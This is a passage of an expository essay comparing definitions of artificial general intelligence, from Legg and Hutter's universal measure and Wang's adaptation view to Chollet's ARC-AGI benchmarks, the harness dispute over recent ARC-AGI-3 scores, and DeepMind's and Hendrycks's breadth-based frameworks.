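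Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a suitable reference computer, this environment has a very large weight. An AIXI built on that computer follows the policy as long as it expects even modest rewards from doing so, and therefore never learns that departing from it would not end the rewards. If the policy is bad, this AIXI can score almost as low as any agent can on the original scale.

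Leike and Hutter can also lower AIXI's score without changing AIXI, by changing how the measure weights environments. They give nearly all the weight to an environment that gives no reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward otherwise. AIXI then scores close to 0, and agents that start with a different action score close to 1. With the right reference computer, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter helped to devise, "entirely subjective".

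Leike and Hutter agree that these computers are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one that could be used to exclude them. Requiring programs to translate easily to and from a standard computer would still leave the standard to be chosen. The translation can also be short even for an unnatural computer. If the obedient AIXI ignores alternatives whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, its computer needs only about ten extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one.

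Chollet's formula also depends on the reference computer, as Gurevich showed, but an evaluator still chooses the tasks and assigns their values. In Υ, each environment's weight depends only on its complexity, so changing the computer changes which environments count most.

### Toward a usable test

Nobody can compute K, so Υ defines intelligence without providing a usable test for it. Legg and Hutter sketch how to build one. An examiner would generate random programs, treat each as an environment, run the agent in it and weight the result by the program's complexity. The examiner could replace K with a complexity measure that also counts a program's running time and is therefore computable.

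Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in his C-Test, which asks people to continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. Every question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the alternatives, which makes the scores less sensitive to the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave intuitively reasonable results with humans, but they object that it is passive, because nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next.

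Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, then developed the idea of an "anytime" test for any biological or artificial system that exists now or in the future. According to the web page of their project, anYnt, the test is called "anytime" because it should converge quickly on the subject's level and give a better estimate the longer the examiner continues. The page adds that science may "some day" be able to measure apes, humans and machines in one practical way. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, still found that it was not simple to build a test from a quantity that computers can approach only in the limit.

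### Adaptation when knowledge and time run short

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019), a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". His definition includes the limits that Legg and Hutter left out.

Wang starts by contrasting intelligence with ordinary computing, in which someone specifies the right output for every input, finds a procedure that produces it, and has a machine carry it out. People manage reasonably well without such a specification, without knowing a procedure, or without enough time to use the one they know. Wang thinks intelligence is about handling these situations. A definition that also covered ordinary programs would make AI the same field as computer science.

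Whether knowledge and resources are insufficient depends on the problem. A system has enough knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and enough resources if it can afford to run it. Wang requires an intelligent system to work in conditions where it generally lacks both:

- It is finite, with roughly constant speed and memory.
- It works in real time. New tasks may arrive at any moment, and a correct solution can become worthless if it comes too late.
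- It is open to any task or information it can take in, even if this conflicts with what it believes or goes beyond its skills.

Openness separates Wang's definition from the "bounded rationality" of Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited information and time. A system with bounded resources could do well by accepting only problems it can handle, but a system that meets Wang's definition must also accept problems it can't.

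Wang includes limits on knowledge and resources in his definition because they give a system a reason to adapt. In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he argues that a system with enough of both for its goals has no need to. The definition therefore excludes animal instinct and any program with a fixed ability, however impressive. It also excludes evolution, because evolutionary changes arise regardless of experience and occur in a species rather than within an individual's lifetime. Wang doesn't consider fixed programs inferior, and says they usually work better in a stable environment. A language model whose parameters stay fixed would presumably qualify, if at all, only through what it learns while working.

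Adaptation in Wang's sense is an attempt, so a system's adjustments can count as intelligent even if the future turns out unlike the past and they make things worse. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying "Yes" wins the note, so after twelve rounds the intelligent answer is "Yes", but the stranger will shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern may survive. Legg and Hutter deal with such cases by averaging performance over environments, where good reasoning should usually succeed. Wang instead judges the attempt by the experience it was based on.

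*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent. This seems right, because Wang holds that intelligence comes in degrees, but his one-line definition gives no way to rank two systems that both adapt, one well and one badly.

Chollet's choices are almost the reverse: success counts, and limits on computing and time don't.

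Legg and Hutter argue that including resource limits in a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, they say, the definition needn't mention them. If some discovery removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat had human-level abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. The rat is a poor counterexample to Wang's view, because he judges a system by whether it can cope when its brain, whatever the size, is not enough, and gives no credit for a smaller brain.

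### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). Their definition keeps adaptation but drops the word "general". They define SAI as intelligence that is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range.

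Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people only seem general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as walking, which is hard for machines. Chess mattered little to survival. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. If his play is as far as human adaptation to chess can go, that adaptation has narrow limits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither, because their memory, time and attention are finite.

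Chollet had used similar evidence to argue for measuring generality on a human scale. Goldfeder and colleagues call his definition the closest to theirs but mark it as inconsistent, because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. This complaint is mostly about the word "general", since Chollet explains what he means by it. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the word matters because it names the field's goal, and that believing human intelligence is general leads researchers to aim only at imitating people.

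Their second disagreement with him is more substantial. Chollet wants to measure progress against people, but they expect systems that learn by playing against themselves or exploring simulations to surpass people without copying them. Tests built around human performance could then fail to measure much of what such systems can do. However, the first half of their own definition requires comparing a system with humans on every human task.

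They measure SAI by how quickly an agent acquires new skills. They consider this more practical than testing performance, which would require an endlessly growing list of benchmarks. But they don't say whether speed means few examples, few hours or little computation. Unlike Chollet's formula, their measure doesn't correct for what a system already knows. They even want systems to acquire broad knowledge of the world beforehand, because it speeds up later learning.

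The paper argues for specialized AI, with the slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. A system that devotes limited resources to one task can usually beat one that divides them among many, and training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at each. The paper's main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. Chollet's vocabulary helps reconcile this preference for specialists with a definition that covers every human task, because the intelligent system adapts broadly while the skill programs it produces are specialists.

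Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the No Free Lunch theorem against definitions with unlimited scope, and call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible. Legg and Hutter had replied in 2007 that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it weights environments unequally. Even so, no finite machine could do well in every computable environment, though a measure can be useful even if no machine can get the highest score.

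### One machine under four definitions

A hypothetical machine starts with about as much knowledge as a person and can learn any human task from as few examples as a person would need. It learns by testing billions of candidate programs, which takes a month in a data center for each task.

Chollet's formula would rate the machine at about human level because the formula ignores computing. Legg and Hutter's environments wait for the agent to move, so the month wouldn't lower its score there either, but its Υ would depend on how well the same search worked in countless simple environments that no person cares about. Wang would object that the machine can't handle tasks arriving in real time. Under the SAI proposal, it matches people if speed means the number of examples but is far slower than them if speed means time.

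Scope matters most to anyone who wants a threshold for AGI. On a scale of human tasks, researchers can find the human level by testing people. But nobody knows where people fall on Υ, and Legg and Hutter suggest that the specialized human brain might not score far above some learning algorithms. SAI covers human tasks and other tasks that are useful, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful", so the limits of its scope are unknown.

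A great player also scores higher than a good one on Υ, because total reward keeps rising as an agent improves. But the fixed-threshold version of Chollet's formula does not count any skill beyond the threshold.

Every test has to end at some point, so a resource limit affects the score even if the definition does not mention one. A slow, thorough learner may beat a quick, careless one or lose to it, depending on when the test ends.

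## Testing skill acquisition with the ARC-AGI benchmarks

Chollet published a benchmark alongside his 2019 definition, which ARC Prize now calls ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize has since added two more versions. Nobody can calculate his formula, so the benchmarks are designed to control its terms instead. The puzzles rely only on Core Knowledge, so other prior knowledge should give little advantage. Every solver gets the same few examples, which limits experience, and each puzzle has its own rule. A system that solves more puzzles under these conditions should be better at learning, unless it has found a way to bypass the conditions.

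### Learning a rule from a few grids

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use colored grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. A puzzle typically shows two to six pairs of grids (Cognizant, *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026). One unknown rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out that rule and apply it to a new grid.

In an invented puzzle with three example pairs, the first input shows a red shape of six cells, a blue one of three and a green one of two. In the output, only the red shape remains, and it has moved to the bottom edge. The rule could be to keep the red shape or to keep the largest. In the second pair, the largest shape is blue and it is the one kept, so the rule isn't to keep red. But in both pairs the shape kept was also the farthest to the left. In the third pair, the largest shape is on the right and is still kept, which leaves size as the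 rule. The largest shape in the test grid is yellow, a color that appeared in none of the examples. The solver has to delete everything else, move the yellow shape to the bottom edge and get every cell right.

Solving this puzzle requires the concepts of objects, size and falling, but no schooling. A system that had memorized thousands of other puzzles might know all these concepts, but it would still have to work out how to combine them here.

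ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but the rules take more steps or give shapes a symbolic meaning within the puzzle. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's paper on the third version, people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and about 300 for one from the second. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that more than 400 people without special training had tried the new puzzles, and that at least two people had solved each one within two attempts. Every puzzle can therefore be solved without special training, but a typical person can't necessarily solve all of them.

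### Scores on the grid puzzles

OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020. That year's competition winner reached about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models then became far larger, but GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024.

Scores rose once systems began to adapt during the test. Entrants in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters using a puzzle's own examples before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, rising to 87.5% with far more computing power. ARC Prize regards o3 and its predecessor o1 as the first language models with some fluid intelligence. Models that don't adapt during the test still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

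Scores were low again on ARC-AGI-2, where the best models reached about 3% in May 2025. In June, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* listed Claude Opus 4 first with 8.6% at $1.93 per puzzle, while o3-pro solved only 4.9% at $7.55 per puzzle. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November. By then, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was 98.5%.

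The competition is harder in that entries must run offline. ARC Prize had offered a grand prize for reaching 85%, which nobody won in 2024 or 2025. In December 2026 it announced that four teams had passed that mark on ARC-AGI-2, with Yi-Chia Chen's entry first at 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

### Ways to score without learning efficiently

ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles private so that developers can't train on the answers. It now believes developers have got around this protection, whether they meant to or not. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. Almost any private puzzle will then resemble one the model has practiced, so the model can work like Chollet's lookup table, but with stored ways of reasoning.

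When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colors. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC-AGI material, but this doesn't show how much that material contributed to its score.

Small specialized models are better evidence that a high score doesn't require general ability. Cognizant, a technology company, trained a model with 75 million parameters on ARC-AGI data alone. After just over four hours of training and testing on a single chip, it had solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-1 score was roughly what o3 scored on a private set. Vakde trained an even cheaper model, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*,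 and points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. Both models learned from very little data, and in that sense they fit Chollet's definition fairly well, but they are limited to one family of puzzles.

The early scores also left out cost, although o3's two results in December 2024 showed how much extra computing could add.

High scores on the grid puzzles of the first two versions did not lead to high scores on the third. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

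### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, form a model of how the game works, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

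Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test companies' models and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. To limit the benefit of practicing on similar games, it made the private games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics. It also compared the games with each other and considered two probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as their separate solutions combined. This check is a rough but usable version of the relative complexity in Chollet's formula.

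#### The human baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a test center in San Francisco, paying $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, seeing it for the first time, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. (It excluded people who rushed through the games without much effort.)

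ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this selection rule and doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but a figure well below 100% is plausible because many testers did not finish their games and unfinished levels count as zero.

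The baseline for a level is the median among the people who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it. If only two out of ten people complete a hard final level, the baseline comes from those two and doesn't represent the median person who tried.

#### Working out a score

For each level a system completes, ARC Prize divides the baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level instead of 50%. Later levels have more weight. The formula is written for five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, although the designers required at least six per game.

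In this invented game, a system completes four levels and fails the last:

| Level | Weight | Baseline actions | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% |

The weighted scores add up to 1 + 0.5 + 1.92 + 1 = 4.42. Dividing this by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 29.5% for the game, although the system completed four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

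A system can get a perfect score on a game without matching the human baseline on every level. Beating the baseline can earn it up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a weaker one, but the score for the whole game is capped at 100%. A system with the maximum on the first four levels could take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still get a perfect score. The printed formula would allow about 68% more, because it caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it.

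ARC Prize has already revised these rules. At launch, it compared systems with the second-best of ten first-time players and gave no credit for beating that player, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. All the leading models scored below 1% under both versions.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The table gives scores on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. The second column of scores is for runs with the Provider Adapter, a harness that ARC Prize added to its reports in September. The standard-harness scores from October onward come from Faisal, and the other figures come from ARC Prize.

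| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The table lists only leading models, which makes progress look much more even than it was. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%, although both did well on ARC-AGI-1.

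Both harnesses give the model the state of the game and receive an action in reply. With the standard harness, the model loses any hidden reasoning it didn't write into its notes. The Provider Adapter keeps this reasoning and also uses compaction, which condenses the older parts of a long conversation so that they fit into the model's working memory.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. Astra's best standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, and its best run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

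The effort setting affected Astra's score far less than the harness did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best standard result. The adapter would have had little hidden reasoning to preserve in that run, which suggests much of its benefit came from giving the model a better record of earlier events in the game.

### Which score measures the model?

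The dispute began before Astra, in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% on the standard harness. OpenAI replied that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this result with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5 got its score on the private games, which are harder, so the two figures don't show which model was better.

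ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. Researchers at Duke University had built one with three public games in mind, and ARC Prize tested it on games they had not seen. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In Chollet's terms, the higher score partly reflected learning that the researchers had done for the model.

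In a statement added to The Decoder's article, Chollet distinguished OpenAI's settings from harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, which he said were off limits. He accepted general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were open to all users of a company's interface, provided that the company reported the settings and the cost. He conceded that this could create a problem of parity between companies.

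When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize published both scores, but the higher one spread more widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers, while TNW describes it as a set of documented features that any developer can call. Both descriptions are partly right, since anyone can use the features with OpenAI's models, but a competitor can't use them with its own.

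ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

The adapter's score seems more relevant to the skill-acquisition definition, which concerns how efficiently a system, including its memory, acquires skills. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, but the model cannot do this under the standard harness. Unlike the Duke harness, the adapter contains no strategy for the games, and it worked on nearly all of the private ones. The standard score still measures a real ability, since a more capable model would take better notes.

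The standard harness is fairer for ranking models, and the choice of harness affects which model ranks higher. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 percentage points on the standard harness in November but trailed it slightly with the adapters.

### How far the Astra result supports the definition

ARC Prize's strongest evidence comes from an adapter run that scored 98.6%, in which Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need much more exploration than people. Instead, it found that the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play about as efficiently as humans once they understand it.

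This result is close to what the skill-acquisition definition requires. Astra needed less experience, measured by the number of actions, than people who succeeded at the same games. The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed, so ARC Prize's description of that baseline as the "median tested human" understates the achievement.

Some of the problems with the grid puzzles remain. Developers can invent practice games just as they can invent practice grids. ARC Prize says it tries to discount systems prepared for the benchmark when compiling its official leaderboard, but it can only keep its own games secret, and it can't tell from a score what a company trained its model on. The competition shows how far specialized engineering can raise a score. In mid-2026 the leading entry, from the research group Tufa Labs, was a small open-source model that played by writing and running Python code,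 according to ARC Prize (2026). In December the group won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. That is higher than Astra's standard score, though on a different set of private games, and few people would call Tufa's system more general than Astra.

Search has also moved from actions to internal planning, which the score doesn't measure. In a 2025 preview competition, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a solution, and the winner scored 12.58%. The squared penalty discourages this on levels that people solve in few moves, but it doesn't apply to plans tested internally between actions. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and Astra wrote its own simulators and planners for individual games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrols. ARC Prize warns against comparing these runs directly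 with people, who had no such tools.

Chollet's formula also does not account for computing, so readers who agree with Wang that limits on time and resources are part of intelligence will conclude less from Astra's result than readers who accept Chollet's definition.

The larger difficulty is that ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, but its games are turn-based, contain no language and take place on a small grid. They also measure only the beginning of learning. ARC Prize designed them so that people could finish within about 20 minutes, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. Many human skills take months or years to acquire, and a system could understand a new game quickly but be unable to build up knowledge over that long. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system learns efficiently in short, closed tasks, but much weaker evidence that it could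 learn a trade or profession.

ARC Prize gives a similar reason for not calling Astra AGI. It says that Astra met the standard it had set, which was to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and reach goals in it without instructions. But it says the benchmark has a "tightly bounded scope and format". Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, nevertheless called Astra the best model the organization had ever tested, in a comment that OpenAI included in its announcement.

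Before this jump, in the spring of 2026, when the best models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement on the test would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize's description of Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization" is consistent with this.

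### Does the target move?

Semafor's headline implied more than progress, and ARC Prize had encouraged such expectations. When it previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, it wrote of the gap between people and machines in learning new environments: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*). Models closed most of this gap on the benchmark within six months of its launch, and ARC Prize responded by planning a harder test, as it had when scores rose on the two earlier versions. A critic could reasonably ask whether ARC Prize would accept any result as evidence of AGI.

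ARC Prize can reply that it was open about its plan to release new versions. Its paper on ARC-AGI-3 described the gap as "definitionally a moving target" and said new versions would be necessary as models improved. On launch day, when every model scored below 1%, Knoop was already discussing annual releases up to a fifth version, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). ARC Prize also warned, before anyone did well, that a top score would not prove AGI. The statement from 2025 makes closing the gap necessary for AGI but does not claim that it is sufficient.

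This answers the charge of changing the rules after the fact, but it doesn't fully answer the critic, because ARC Prize had also offered a sufficient condition for AGI. In March 2025 it said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI. No finite series of tests can show that a system has met this condition, because someone may still find such a task later, though a single good example would show that the system falls short. The best available evidence would be a long and serious search that finds none.

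The next version may make the condition harder to apply. ARC Prize aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test what the organizers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas. The earlier versions were persuasive because ordinary people could solve tasks that the best models could not. If most people also fail the new tasks, a model's failure on them will not show that it learns less efficiently than a person.

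## General intelligence as breadth of human-level ability

ARC-AGI-3 tests a few minutes of learning in one kind of environment. Supporters of the breadth definition would test a much wider range of abilities, and they care less about how a system acquired them. They start from people, the only example of general intelligence that most researchers accept. Human minds combine many abilities, so a machine that is general in the same sense should have those abilities too, and researchers can test each one.

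This approach has a practical advantage over Chollet's formula, which nobody can calculate. Psychologists have spent more than a century developing tests that measure mental abilities separately, and researchers can adapt these tests for machines. The results also show where a machine is weak, which a single number for learning efficiency would not.

Chollet objected in 2019 to benchmarks that combine many tasks, because developers can prepare a system for each task in advance. Supporters of breadth accept such preparation. They would say that a machine that learned calculus from thousands of exercises can do calculus, just as they would say of a student. They object only if the machine has memorized answers and can't solve a new problem of the same kind.

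### Levels of AGI

In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed grading AI systems instead of drawing one line between AGI and everything else. They called their scheme "Levels of AGI" and compared it to the standard levels of automation for cars.

"Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and concludes that a good one should describe what a system can do, not how it does it. A system therefore needs neither consciousness nor human-like thought to qualify. It doesn't need a body either, although physical skills would make it more general. It does need metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help.

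The scheme has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
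| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A system at the 50th percentile does at least as well as half of the comparison group. From level 2 upward, that group contains only adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the Competent level harder to reach than it sounds. Most adults have never learned to program, translate Japanese or read an X-ray, and a machine that matched the median practitioner of each would have a wider range of skills than almost any person.

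A system's overall level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall.

Several rival definitions of AGI fit on the scale. Morris and colleagues match Legg's informal definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, to Competent AGI. They match the OpenAI charter's definition to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. The charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous, but Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately because people might choose to use even a very capable system only as a consultant.

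They did not build a test or list the tasks. They say only that a system should have to pass a very high share of them, but probably less than 100%, since people have gaps too. To show that a system is not an AGI at some level, a tester would need to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. They expect that a good enough system's remaining failures would eventually be too unusual to matter in practice.

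The table has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know how general it is. Their scale runs from G.0, for a system that can't do any task, to G.5, for one that can do every human cognitive task. They rate AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, G.1 because it plays a single game. They give Waymo's self-driving cars G.2 for handling the group of tasks involved in driving, and ChatGPT-3.5 G.3 for working across several domains.

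Morris and colleagues had already defined generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, so the objection applies to their table more than to their idea. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has the opposite weakness, because it counts domains but barely measures how well a system does in each. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model with access to tools, the same G.3 as ChatGPT-3.5. A fuller description would give the share of tasks on which a system reaches each level of performance.

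### Ten domains from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives two models numerical scores. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio; Gary Marcus, who later disputed Huang's claim; and Kevin McGrew, whose work on CHC theory supplies much of the framework.

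"A Definition of AGI" takes ten domains from the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory and makes each worth 10% of the total score. The scores below come from the paper's December 2025 version, and the sample items are shortened.

| Domain | Sample item | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete? | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Which letter is missing in "do_r"? | 6% | 10% |
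| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Would a shopper know that the chips in a can are moldy? | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe how Napoleon won in South Africa (he never fought there) | 4% | 4% |
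| Visual processing | Which flat pattern can't fold into a cube? | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Do "tref" and "gref" rhyme? | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities with their own weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4% of the total score, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs 2% each, and planning and adaptation 1% each. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation. This ability is close to what ARC-AGI-3 measures, but it has the same weight here as keeping a musical beat.

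GPT-5's weakest domain was long-term memory storage, where it scored zero out of ten. In the sample items, the model has to supply, for example, the ending of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday, or a balance sheet in a format discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this weakness to amnesia, because the models have to relearn the context in every interaction, and call it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

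Developers can work around the problem by putting a long record of earlier work into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a system uses a strong ability, here working memory, to make up for a missing one. They say this workaround takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. One remedy they suggest is a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it works.

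A score of 100% would mean AGI, but few graduates would get it, because it requires mastery of everything on the list, including calculus, the Congress of Vienna, the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and judgments about musical pitch.

The published scores are also getting old. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so the 57% describes a model from 2025 and can't settle a dispute about GPT-6 Astra. The framework describes tasks instead of providing a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model and the tests are easy to keep up to date. For the same reason, two graders could give the same model different totals.

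### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues compared machines with an imagined well-educated adult. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Legg, propose testing real people on the same tasks as the machines. They argue that earlier benchmarks did not cover all of human cognition or offer robust comparisons with people.

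They list ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- Perception, which extracts information from the senses.
- Generation, which produces speech, text, movements or actions on a computer.
- Attention, which focuses on what matters.
- Learning, which acquires knowledge and skills.
- Memory, which stores and retrieves information.
- Reasoning, which draws valid conclusions.
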